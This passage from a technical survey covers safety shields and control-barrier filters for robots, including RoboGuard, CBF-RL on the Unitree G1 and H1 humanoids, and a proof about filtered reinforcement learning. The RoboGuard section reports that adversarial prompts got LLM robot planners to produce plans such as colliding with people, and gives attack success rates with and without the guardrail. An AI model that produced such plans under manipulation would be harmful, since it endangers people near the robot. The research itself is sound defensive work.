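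Alshiekh and colleagues ran all the original experiments in small simulations: robots in two grid worlds, a car driving round a block, a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest, and the water tank. Each shield with a reported build time took two seconds or less to build. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the grid worlds, only unshielded learners ended up with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In Seaquest, shielding made no difference to the score but prevented all violations of the two rules about when the submarine could surface. These results showed that the method could work with several learning algorithms, but they were weak evidence about real robots because the models of the grid worlds were exact.

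Later researchers relaxed the worst-case assumption. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the robot can then keep its risk of failure over a fixed number of steps below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course at each step. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. With thresholds of 3% and 5%, it took a shorter route between buildings, learned faster than an unshielded drone and earned more reward.

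However, the threshold doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of a crash, the robot can take it at each of four steps, and the limit is 10% over the whole run. The shield allows the shortcut every time, because the robot could behave perfectly from then on. A robot that takes it four times crashes in 34% of runs. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but prefer the threshold to tracking all past risks, which is harder to compute and tends to be too cautious.

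### RoboGuard: writing the rules while the robot runs

The shields above need a complete list of hazards in advance, which isn't possible for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and explores unfamiliar buildings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) proposes RoboGuard, which writes the formulas while the robot is working.

The robot's planner is a language model that composes plans from a few commands, such as `goto(region)` and `inspect(object)`. The robot also keeps a map listing the regions it can enter and the objects and people it has detected in each. Before deployment, the designer gives RoboGuard general rules in plain English. The main experiments used three: respect privacy, don't harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas.

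A second language model applies each rule to the current map and writes the result in LTL. If the map shows a construction area, for example, the formula might be

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{construction\_area\_1})$$

This second model receives the rules, the map and the list of commands, but never the user's instruction, so a malicious user can't manipulate it directly. A conventional program then joins the formulas with "and", converts them into an automaton and uses it to check the proposed plan. If the plan satisfies the combined formula, the robot carries it out. Ravichandran and colleagues say that repairing a failed plan keeps as much of it as safety allows, but their published algorithm either approves the whole plan or returns the safety formula in its place.

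RoboGuard checks which commands the plan contains and in what order, then checks again as the map changes. Unlike the drone's shield, it doesn't solve a game. It has no model of how people move, so it can't plan for someone stepping into the robot's path. The robot's ordinary motion control handles collision avoidance on the way to a permitted region.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. They phrased each request in ten ways and simulated three types of environment. The planner alone refused nearly all plainly worded requests and produced unsafe plans in 1.3% of tests. Adversarial prompts, written to get round such refusals, raised that figure to 92.3%, and RoboGuard cut it to 2.3%. When the attacker could also see RoboGuard's internal workings, 5.2% of attacks succeeded. RoboGuard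 didn't block any of the harmless comparison tasks.

On a physical wheeled robot, adversarial prompts produced unsafe plans in all 35 tests without RoboGuard and in none of the 35 tests with it. By the calculation in the first section, 35 tests without an unsafe plan are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 8%.

The remaining failures in simulation came from the formulas, not from the check. In some tests, for instance, the second model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In a set of tests in an office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the model reasoned step by step before writing its formulas, compared with 12.8% when it wrote them directly.

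Other researchers use similar designs. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) also derives its rules from general principles and the current scene before the system processes the user's instruction. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into runtime monitors. One monitor stops a robot from mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite (bleach), which would release chlorine gas.

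### How often the formula is wrong

All these systems depend on a correct translation from English into logic. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) measured how often current translators produce a formula that isn't logically equivalent to the reference answer.

| Translator | Visiting places and handling objects | Unfamiliar nested rules | Commands for a mine rover |
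|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.5% | 26.7% | 3.8% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 20.0% | 33.7% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 19.9% | 47.8% | 16.4% |

The first two models run in data centres, while the other two are small enough for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Schön and colleagues' translator selects from fixed options instead of generating text, so its formulas always obey the grammar of LTL, but many have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a larger gap between grammar and meaning. Its tools raised the share of a small language model's formulas that were grammatically valid from 10.0% to 92.8%, but raised the share with the right meaning only from 7.1% to 38.5%.

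One wrong operator can make a rule require almost nothing. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, give the example of a blind that "must remain closed for the next 5 minutes". A model translated this as $F_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$, which the blind satisfies if it is closed for a single instant. The correct formula is $G_{[0,300]}\,\text{closed}$. Specialists can make similar mistakes. In Tumova and colleagues' tutorial, the formula for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor contains $\neg G\,\text{epoxy}$, which requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some point. To keep the robot off the epoxy at all times, the formula should contain $G\,\neg\text{epoxy}$.

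Ye and Yin address this by translating each formula back into English, so that the user can correct it without reading any logic. They tested this on 500 requirements written by experts. The two best models got about 89% right at the first attempt and 99.2% after corrections. Most of the benefit came from telling the model what was wrong, since just telling it to try again helped much less. Another language model stood in for the user in this test, but human experts later checked 634 formulas that the system had accepted and found five wrong (0.8%).

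Even at that rate, a robot with 100 rules has a 55% chance of having at least one wrong rule, if each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong. RoboGuard also writes new formulas whenever the map changes, without anyone checking them, so the error rates for first attempts are more relevant to it, although many of its formulas are simple prohibitions. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) partly addresses this with a translator that can withhold a formula when its confidence is low, with a bound on the rate of incorrect formulas. When it withholds one, the designer has to decide what the robot does without that rule.

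### What the guarantee covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always complies with its safety formula, whatever the planner proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same for their shields, provided the model includes everything the surroundings can do. Neither proof covers a mistake in the formula. If the drone's rule were $\neg G\,\text{crash}$ (it does not always crash) instead of $G\,\neg\text{crash}$ (it never crashes), the program would correctly solve a game based on the wrong rule.

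An object missing from the map has a similar effect. In one test, the physical robot was prompted to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot's camera detected someone and they were added to the map, RoboGuard wrote a rule and blocked the collision. If the camera had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule to enforce.

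The guarantee also fails if something happens that the model rules out. For example, if a gust can push the drone two cells east instead of one, the drone could hit the building at 4C when it flies north from 2B, the only action the shield allows there. Adding stronger gusts to the model and solving the game again fixes this but removes 2B and 1A from the winning region. A drone that takes off from 1A then has no safe action, so no shield can guarantee its safety. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. Tumova and colleagues describe the same dilemma for underwater robots in strong currents, where overestimating the disturbance can rule out every plan and underestimating it can lead to catastrophic failure.

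Designers also have to decide what happens after the model proves wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in surroundings that match the model, so their construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the robot. From then on, every action counts as safe, and the shield stops intervening just when something unexpected has happened. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a separate fallback for a robot outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or allowing only the least risky action.

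## The Unitree G1 humanoid: training with a filter and then removing it

A shield needs a finite map, but a humanoid's speed and joint angles vary continuously. Engineers often build safety filters for such robots from control barrier functions, which limit how fast the robot may approach a hazard. In 2025, researchers at Caltech used such a filter while training policies for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, and removed it before the robot walked. Other researchers have kept the filter on, and their results show that a policy can come to depend on it.

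### A speed limit that tightens with distance

A control barrier function $h$ gives every state a number, and the robot should stay where that number is zero or more. The function qualifies if the robot always has at least one action that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive rate constant that the designer chooses. When $h$ is zero, the condition forbids any further decrease, so by Nagumo's theorem a robot that starts in the permitted region stays there.

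If $h$ is the distance to an obstacle, the condition limits the closing speed to $\alpha h$. With a rate constant $\alpha$ of 2 per second, a robot can approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away, but only 0.4 m/s from 0.2 m. A robot that always approaches at the limit covers most of the distance quickly but never reaches the obstacle. Starting from 1 m, it is 13.5 cm away after one second and 1.8 cm after two.

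The filter has to turn an impermissible request into a permissible one. Let $v_p$ be the velocity that the policy proposes, and let $a = \nabla h$ be the direction in which $h$ increases fastest. If the robot can set its velocity directly, then $\dot h = a \cdot v$, and the condition becomes $a \cdot v \ge b$ with $b = -\alpha h$. The filter looks for the closest velocity to $v_p$ that satisfies this. If $v_p$ satisfies it already, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise the closest permitted velocity lies on the boundary $a \cdot v = b$, and the shortest path to a boundary runs perpendicular to it, which here means along $a$. So the answer has the form $v_p + k a$. Putting this into the boundary equation gives $k$, and the result is

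$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_p + \frac{b - a \cdot v_p}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

Suppose the obstacle is 1 m straight ahead and the policy outputs a velocity of 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways. Then $a = (-1, 0)$, $b = -2$ and $a \cdot v_p = -3$. Because $a \cdot v_p$ is 1 less than $b$, the filter cuts the forward speed to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the obstacle were 0.2 m away, the filter would cut the forward speed to 0.4 m/s. With several constraints there is generally no such formula, and the computer has to solve a quadratic program, a small optimization problem with a squared-error objective and linear constraints.

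The formula assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly, which the cart from the first section can't do. The rule allows 3 m/s at 1.5 m from the wall, but the cart can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so it needs 2.25 m to stop from that speed. Distance alone is therefore not a control barrier function for the cart.

### CBF-RL: filter the action and penalize the override

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) first tests its method on a simulated disc that has to reach a goal among obstacles. The paper defines $h$ as the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which leaves only one constraint at a time. The formula above therefore applies, and the simulator can run 4,096 copies in parallel without solving an optimization problem for each.

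At every training step, the policy proposes a velocity, the filter corrects it, and the disc moves at the corrected velocity. The learner also receives an extra reward term that depends on what the policy proposed:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(a \cdot v_p - b,\ 0) + \exp\left(-\frac{\|v_p - v_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

Both parts are zero if the filter does not change the proposal. For the proposal in the example, the first part is −1 and the second is −0.98, using the paper's $\sigma$ of 0.5. The navigation task multiplies the sum by 100, so the proposal would lose 198 points. A step at full speed towards the goal earns 20 points, and a collision itself loses only 1. The learner therefore gets nearly all its information about safety from the overrides.

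Yang and colleagues tested the finished policies in 1,000 random layouts. These are the success rates without any added disturbance:

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty (CBF-RL) | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter performed almost perfectly with the filter on, but with the filter removed it did worse than a policy trained with no protection. The combined method did much better without the filter, although the number of layouts it failed on still rose from 10 to 73.

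That result is mostly due to the penalty. Training with the penalty alone gave a success rate only 0.8 percentage points lower, a difference of eight layouts, which could be chance. The filter sped up learning and prevented collisions during training. It also seems to have improved robustness. Under random disturbances to the disc's motion, the combined method scored 91.7% with its filter removed, compared with 87.6% for the penalty-only method.

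### Why a policy comes to depend on its filter

As with shields that correct actions, the policy may never learn to avoid what the filter rejects. In the example above, requests for 2.5, 3 and 10 m/s straight ahead all become 2 m/s and earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. Without the filter, the robot carries out whichever of these requests the policy happened to learn. A penalty on overrides makes the rewards differ, since a request for 10 m/s is penalized more than one for 2.5 m/s.

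The size of the penalty has to be tuned. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Their filter checked each action by simulating 20 steps ahead. The highest possible score was 250.

| Weight of the override penalty | Score with the filter | Score without it |
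|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the weight that gave the best filtered score, the drone could barely follow the path once the filter was removed. A weight ten times larger made the unfiltered score about as good as the filtered one, and lowered the filtered score only slightly. But the score measures only how well the drone follows the path, and every policy still violated the limits without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter on.

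Adding a filter to a policy that trained without one also reduces performance. The drone trained without a filter or any penalty scored 222.1 without the filter and 200.2 with it. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the filter stops the drone from following the path outside the permitted area. The rest occurs because the policy never trained with the filter's corrections, so its actions keep working against them.

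Apart from aliasing, a filter can cause dependence by preventing every near-collision during training, so the policy never practises getting out of one. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured the combined effect of both causes in a simulation where three robots cross a space with four obstacles. A policy trained with a filter but without an override penalty collided in 98.3% of episodes after they removed the filter.

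The remedy has two parts. The learner estimates values only for the corrected actions the robots carried out, which avoids aliasing. The program also generates states in which robots are about to collide, calculates the filter's output in each, and trains the policy to copy it, so no robot has to enter those states. The first part alone reduced collisions to 8.0% of episodes, and adding the second eliminated them. Across six settings, policies that relied only on nearby sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 0.17% on the average collision rate in those settings.

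Gadipudi and colleagues also retested CBF-RL. With one robot, it collided in at most 4% of episodes, but with three, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 67.3%, depending on the setting. They had rebuilt CBF-RL on a different learning algorithm, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that success with one robot among fixed obstacles may not carry over to several moving robots.

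They also prove a limit on how far the policy can intrude on the safety boundary after the filter is removed. Suppose the unfiltered policy breaks the barrier condition by at most $\nu$, so that $\dot h \ge -\alpha h - \nu$ in every state it visits. When $h$ has fallen to $-\nu/\alpha$, the right-hand side is zero and $h$ can't fall any further. With a rate constant $\alpha$ of 2 per second, a policy that exceeds the permitted closing speed by up to 0.1 m/s can intrude by at most 5 cm, which a 5 cm margin would cover. However, $\nu$ is hard to establish. Their bound on the collision probability assumes that the training states cover the ones the robot will meet. It also applies only to robots that set their velocity directly. For robots that control their acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues rely on tests.

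### Obstacles and stairs

For the G1, Yang and colleagues trained policies that control the 12 joints of the lower body 50 times a second. They used a separate barrier $h$ for each task. In the obstacle task, $h$ is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. In the stair task, $h$ is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, because catching a toe on the riser is a common failure.

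In the obstacle trial, a camera located the obstacles. The operators' velocity commands would have walked the robot into them, but it changed its own velocity and went around. It then climbed 14 cm steps made of wooden pallets. On the stairs, it had no view of the terrain and relied on its joint and motion sensors. In another indoor test, the robot climbed 30 cm steps, while a policy trained without the barrier clipped a riser and stumbled. The CBF-RL policy also climbed two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

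These trials show that the behaviour transfers from simulation to a physical humanoid, but the paper doesn't report the number of attempts or falls, so the failure rate is unknown. The paper's safety theorem establishes that $h$ stays above a bound, apart from an error that shrinks with the simulator's time step, but only for a simplified robot with the filter on. The G1 walked with the filter off, and its legs can't set its velocity at will, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Nothing checks at runtime whether the policy still satisfies the barrier condition.

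Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues at Amazon (2026) have since applied the method to carrying heavy loads in *HULK*. They built a barrier around the capture point, which is roughly where the robot would have to step to come to rest. In simulation, adding the barrier to the training of one of their G1 policies improved a combined measure of balance by 35.7%. They also run the finished policy without a filter, so the robot doesn't have to run a simplified model of itself and a solver alongside the network.

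### Fine-tuning a humanoid to work with its filter

Many humanoids use a motion tracker, a policy that turns a reference movement into joint commands. The reference might be a recording of a person reaching for a shelf, and it may pass through an obstacle that wasn't there during the recording. A filter can block the movement, but *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) found that an existing tracker and a filter often work badly together.

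They give three reasons. First, the filter's corrections disturb the robot's balance in ways the tracker didn't encounter in training. Second, the tracker is rewarded for following the reference, so it keeps pushing the hand towards the obstacle while the filter pushes it back, and the arm oscillates. Third, the tracker has no information about the obstacle. If a ball sits just to the left of the hand's path in one scene and just to the right in another, the tracker's inputs are identical, so it can't move the hand the correct way in both.

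The method, CoFiT, continues the tracker's training with the filter on and keeps it on after training. The tracker receives a short description of the nearest constraint, which the filter already calculates: the value of $h$, how fast it is changing, which changes in the joint commands would move the robot away, and how much room remains. It also receives a history of recent constraints and corrections. Penalties discourage large corrections, proposals that break the barrier condition, and cases where the filter has to relax a constraint because no set of motor torques satisfies them all.

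The researchers tested two trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, in simulated household scenes. The table shows the share of time spent in violation, with the filter on in every test.

| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.75% | 20.45% |
| With the filter | 19.31% | 14.20% |
| With the filter and penalties | 15.48% | 13.38% |
| With the filter and constraint information | 5.01% | 12.40% |
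| CoFiT (filter, penalties and information) | 1.71% | 11.27% |

Giving the policy information about the obstacle helped more than penalties did, especially for TWIST2. A penalty marks a movement as bad, but without that information the policy can't detect when the same situation recurs.

On a physical G1, the reference movement took the robot's hand into a protected zone around a basketball. Each tracker made the movement ten times after CoFiT and ten times after further training without the filter, with the filter on in every trial. With the ordinary TWIST2 tracker, the robot thrashed so violently that operators pressed the emergency stop in five of the ten trials. With CoFiT, they never had to press it, and the share of time in violation fell from 46.85% to 8.13%. The sample is small, but a split of five to none would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

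SONIC benefited less from CoFiT, which reduced its time in violation from 7.64% to 5.24% but more than doubled its average tracking error, from 5.45 to 12.17 cm. Neither version needed an emergency stop.

The remaining violations show that a filter on a real robot differs from the one in the theorem. The real filter holds each command until the next calculation, relies on an imperfect model of the robot, and can relax its own constraints. Mohnot and colleagues therefore measure how well the robot keeps to its limits and don't claim an unconditional guarantee.

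### Filtering accelerations on the Unitree H1

As the cart showed, a limit on speed alone doesn't suit a machine whose motors control acceleration. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, apply the barrier condition one level down. For a joint at distance $d$ from its limit, moving towards it at speed $v$, the simplest version restricts the acceleration towards the limit to

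$$\dot v \le \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\, d - \lambda v$$

where $\lambda$ is again a rate constant. Applied to the cart at 2.5 m and 3 m/s, with $\lambda = 4$ per second, the rule gives −2 m/s², so the cart must brake as hard as it can. A quarter of a second later, it is 1.81 m away at 2.5 m/s, and the rule demands 2.75 m/s², which its brakes can't supply. The filter's program then has no solution, even though the cart needs only 1.56 m to stop. Filters that combine several limits can run into this on real robots, and they need a fallback for it.

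The filter for the H1, a larger Unitree humanoid, covers joint positions, joint velocities, motor torques and collisions between parts of the body. It looks for accelerations that satisfy every limit while staying as close as possible to the policy's commands. The policy had already been trained with a constraint method that ends episodes at random when the robot breaks a limit, so the tests show what a runtime filter adds to safety training.

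On the physical robot, the policy alone broke limits 10.04 times a second, and adding the filter cut this to 0.80. Almost all of the improvement came from eliminating motor torque violations. The policy had been trained to stay within the torque limits but still broke them 8.97 times a second without the filter, compared with 3.14 in simulation. Joint velocity violations, which the training hadn't covered, fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 a second, and a second version of the filter raised them to 1.32. Clipping excessive torques would probably have prevented the torque violations too, but the researchers tested clipping in simulation only. There it did nothing to prevent joint limit violations or self-collisions, both of which the filter eliminated.

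In 200 simulated trials at high speed, every run of the policy alone ended when the robot exceeded a joint limit or hit itself, after a median of 2.59 seconds. With the filter, every run ended in a fall, after a median of 3.10 seconds. The filter worked as intended, because its constraints did not include falling.

With the filter on, the simulated robot had no violations. The physical robot did, partly because its model was inaccurate. The mass in the manufacturer's description was off by more than 8 kg. The researchers corrected the model by hand and added an estimator for unexplained forces. Their analysis shows only that the robot stays within some distance of its permitted region, and that distance grows with the remaining error. Even this guarantee fails when the filter's optimization problem has no solution, which sometimes happened on uneven ground in simulation. For those cases,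 the researchers tried two fallbacks, damping the joints and returning control to the policy with clipped torques, and found no significant difference in how long the robot stayed up.

### A filter on a frozen vision-language-action model

AEGIS, the runtime filter in the SafeDojo comparison, requires no training of the robot's policy. *VLSA* attaches it to an existing vision-language-action model without changing that model's parameters. A second model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the object most likely to be in the way. Depth cameras locate that object, and the program encloses it and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids. The barrier function is the distance between the ellipsoids, and the filter makes the smallest change to the gripper's motion that satisfies the barrier condition.

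On SafeLIBERO, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because a robot that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The developers observed that the filter can steer the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, from which the model fails to recover. This may also help explain why the same filter reduced task completion in SafeDojo's tests.

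The paper proves that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if both ellipsoids enclose their objects. That assumption failed in most of the remaining collisions, because the second model named the wrong object, the program misjudged an object's position, or the clean-up of the camera data trimmed off part of an object. Other collisions involved the rest of the arm, which the filter doesn't protect.

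### Removing the filter or keeping it

Saving computation is a weak reason to remove the filter from a single robot, even though a humanoid carries a limited computer and must act many times a second. The navigation filter in CBF-RL is one line of arithmetic. The full filter on the H1 takes about 0.35 milliseconds, under 15% of the time between commands, and AEGIS takes about the same, under 2% of its cycle. The case for removal is stronger for teams of robots. Gadipudi and colleagues' joint filter takes 16.9 milliseconds for 20 robots, a third of the control period, and must have the state of every robot before it can run. Their unfiltered policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot and needs no communication.

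Noisy state estimates are a more serious objection. If the distance to an obstacle is overestimated by 20 cm, a filter with a rate constant of 2 per second allows an approach speed 0.4 m/s too high. A policy trained on noisy observations can learn to allow for the noise. On the stairs, the G1 had no measurement of the next riser, so a filter could not have calculated $h$. In the obstacle trial, however, the policy already had estimates of the obstacles' positions from the camera, and a filter could have used them too.

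Poor perception also limits what a policy can learn from a filter. In *PAC-MAN*, Yang, Li and Ames (2026) trained G1 policies to dodge balls using a head-mounted depth camera. In simulated sequences of throws, a policy trained without a barrier succeeded 86% of the time. Training with a detailed barrier for the whole body reduced this to 76%, apparently because the policy couldn't see the ball well enough to learn to avoid it that precisely. Switching the filter on at runtime raised the rate to 90%, but only because the simulator supplied the ball's exact position, which the physical robot can't measure. A policy trained with a simpler barrier and run without it reached 89%, so removing the filter was the practical choice. On the physical robot, that policy dodged 19 of 20 throws, though with so few throws its true success rate could be as low as 78%.

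Even a filter with perfect information can fail to prevent unsafe behavior. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looks ahead with an exact simulator on existing vision-language-action models. The filter improved safety by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all combinations of model and benchmark, but more than a third of episodes in one combination were still unsafe.

The main reason to keep a filter is that it doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. The H1 policy, for example, broke limits in the real world that it had been trained to respect. A filter applies the same condition even in situations unlike the policy's training, and engineers can add a new limit without retraining. The independence is only partial, because a filter that uses the same camera as the policy will miss the same obstacles. A filter can also cause trouble when the policy isn't prepared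 for it, as the thrashing G1 shows. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore treats using the same filter in training and deployment as critical, so that the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. According to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), this arrangement need not reduce long-run performance under certain conditions.

CBF-RL's results support keeping the filter wherever the robot can measure what the filter needs. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 99.0% of layouts with the filter on, with or without disturbances, and was also the best of the four policies with the filter off. Training a policy to work without the filter therefore also prepares it to work with one, and limits the damage if the filter fails. Where a full filter is too slow, a robot can still check whether each action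 satisfies the barrier condition, which requires no solver. Gadipudi and colleagues plan to monitor their policies this way to find the states that need more training. A robot that used the check for protection would also need a fallback for actions that fail it.

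## A proof that a filter need not cost performance, and its conditions

Many researchers expect a safety filter to make a learning robot perform worse. The filter may forbid actions that would have earned more reward. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that never tries unsafe actions may also learn less about how its surroundings behave. And if a policy keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects, the two work against each other, as they did in the humanoid that thrashed beside the basketball.

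*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac, October 2025) proves that a safety filter need not lower the performance a robot finally reaches. If the filter is ideal and stays on during both training and use, the robot can perform as well as the best policy that never fails. Practical filters meet these strict conditions only approximately.

### The filter as part of the environment

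The proof treats the filter as part of the learner's environment, like the motors and brakes. The learner proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the filter turns it into $\varphi(s,a)$, and the learner observes only the resulting state and reward. With $p$ for the original transition probabilities and $r$ for the original reward, the filtered decision process has

$$p_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = p\big(s' \mid s, \varphi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\varphi(s,a) = r\big(s, \varphi(s,a)\big)$$

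This is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a standard algorithm can learn in it without any information about the filter.

Oh and colleagues compare it with a second problem, earning as much reward as possible with a failure probability of exactly zero. This requirement is stricter than a cost budget, which limits only an average. In each state $s$, the second problem permits only the actions in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, the set of actions after which every possible next state is still in the safe set.

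A perfect filter always outputs an action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ and never changes an action that is already in that set. For the cart at 2.5 m and 3 m/s, the safe actions are all braking rates from about 0.33 to 2 m/s², so a perfect filter must leave any of these unchanged. It can replace a rejected action with any safe one, including full braking or the gentlest permissible braking.

### Why the best scores are equal

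Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total reward obtainable from state $s$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. In the filtered process it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big\{ r\big(s,\varphi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \varphi(s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

and in the problem that forbids failure it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big]\Big\}$$

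As $a$ ranges over all possible proposals, a perfect filter outputs every safe action and nothing else. Both equations therefore maximize over the same set of actions, so they are the same equation. Because of the discount, this equation has only one solution, for the same reason that ShieldVLA's discounted safety value is unique. The best achievable score from any safe state is therefore the same in both problems.

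Training rarely finds the best policy, so the proof has a second step for policies that come close. A policy that runs through the same filter after training gets the same score as it did in the filtered process. If that score is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered process, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the score of the best policy that never fails. Because this step requires the filter to stay on, the theorem gives no assurance about policies run without it, such as the ones that collided in the previous section.

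The proof compares the filtered policy with policies that never fail. A policy that may fail can still get a higher reward, as in the example of the drone whose target path left the permitted area, but that difference comes from the safety limit, not the filter.

Besides a perfect filter, the theorem requires bounded rewards and episodes that start in the safe set. The dynamics, rewards and filter must not change over time. The learning algorithm must also converge, which usually requires it to keep exploring enough of the filtered process. Proofs of convergence exist for simple methods, such as Q-learning with a table entry for every state and action, but generally not for the large neural networks that control robots. The theorem also gives no upper bound on training time.

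### Two filters on a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheeled car in Safety-Gymnasium, the benchmark for cost budgets. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed spot in a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a walled square. Hitting a pillar or crossing a wall counts as a failure.

The car observes 72 quantities in one task and 40 in the other, far too many for computing the safe set on a grid. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy and a network that estimates the safety value, and built two filters from them:

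- The value-based filter trusts the network. It switches to the fallback when the estimated safety value is below a threshold.
- The simulated-fallback filter predicts what would happen if the car took the proposed action and then followed the fallback for up to 100 steps. It allows the action if the simulated car comes practically to a standstill without a failure on the way.

A parked car stays safe indefinitely, so the second filter's check is sound as long as the simulation is accurate. With this filter, the car had no violations during training in either task with any of five random seeds. The value-based filter allowed some violations because the network's estimates contain errors, but it had fewer than the two unfiltered baselines. These were CPO, which limits the average cost at each update, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose only safety measure here was to end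 the episode after a failure.

The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as the baselines. In the Circle task, the simulated-fallback filter also led to faster learning and a higher final reward than any other method. This is probably because an unfiltered car often hits the wall when it tries to go fast, so the filter prevents many wasted attempts. The filter made less difference in the Goal task, where the shortest route often misses the obstacles anyway.

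These results fit the theorem but don't test it closely, since nobody knows what the best never-failing policy would score. A filtered car's win over plain SAC mainly shows that SAC hadn't found the best policy. The comparison with CPO was also uneven, because CPO's network had 64 units per layer and the others had 256. The count of zero violations covers only the task training, which lasted 100,000 or 150,000 steps. It leaves out any crashes during the two million steps of training the fallback beforehand. However, the same fallback can serve many tasks if the car and the hazards stay the same.

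### When a condition fails

Suppose the cart starts at rest 8 m from the wall and has to stop at the wall as soon as possible. With a perfect filter, its best policy accelerates at 2 m/s² for the first 4 m and brakes at 2 m/s² for the rest, which takes 4 seconds. If the filter instead requires twice the stopping distance, the cart must keep $v^2 \le 2d$. It reaches this limit after 2.67 m, at 3.27 m/s, and must then brake at 1 m/s² or more. The trip takes at least 4.9 seconds, and training cannot recover the extra 0.9 seconds. The proof still works for this filter if the safe set is replaced with the smaller region the filter allows, but it then guarantees only the best policy that stays inside that region.

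In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured a similar loss on a simulated machine much like the cart, with a reward that attracts it to points beyond the permitted area. The best possible controller scored −219.4. They also trained policies through a barrier filter that ignored the machine's limited acceleration. The policy trained with a cautious setting scored −241.4, while the one trained with a looser setting scored −187.5 but broke the limit in every episode. Krasowski and colleagues warn of the extreme case, in which a filter is so cautious that the car can only stand at the side of the road for ever.

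A filter also can't make an unsafe starting state safe. If the cart starts 1 m from the wall at 3 m/s, it needs 2.25 m to stop, so $A_{\text{safe}}$ is empty and the perfect filter has no action to output.

Changing dynamics are also a problem, because no single fixed filter is perfect for the cart on both wet and dry floors, as the first section showed. The theorem also requires safety under every possible disturbance, however rare. If the engineers model gusts with a bell curve, which has no upper limit, a gust strong enough to push the cart into the wall is always possible, so the safe set is empty. They have to assume a maximum gust, and the guarantee holds only while gusts stay within that limit.

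### Many proposals, one action

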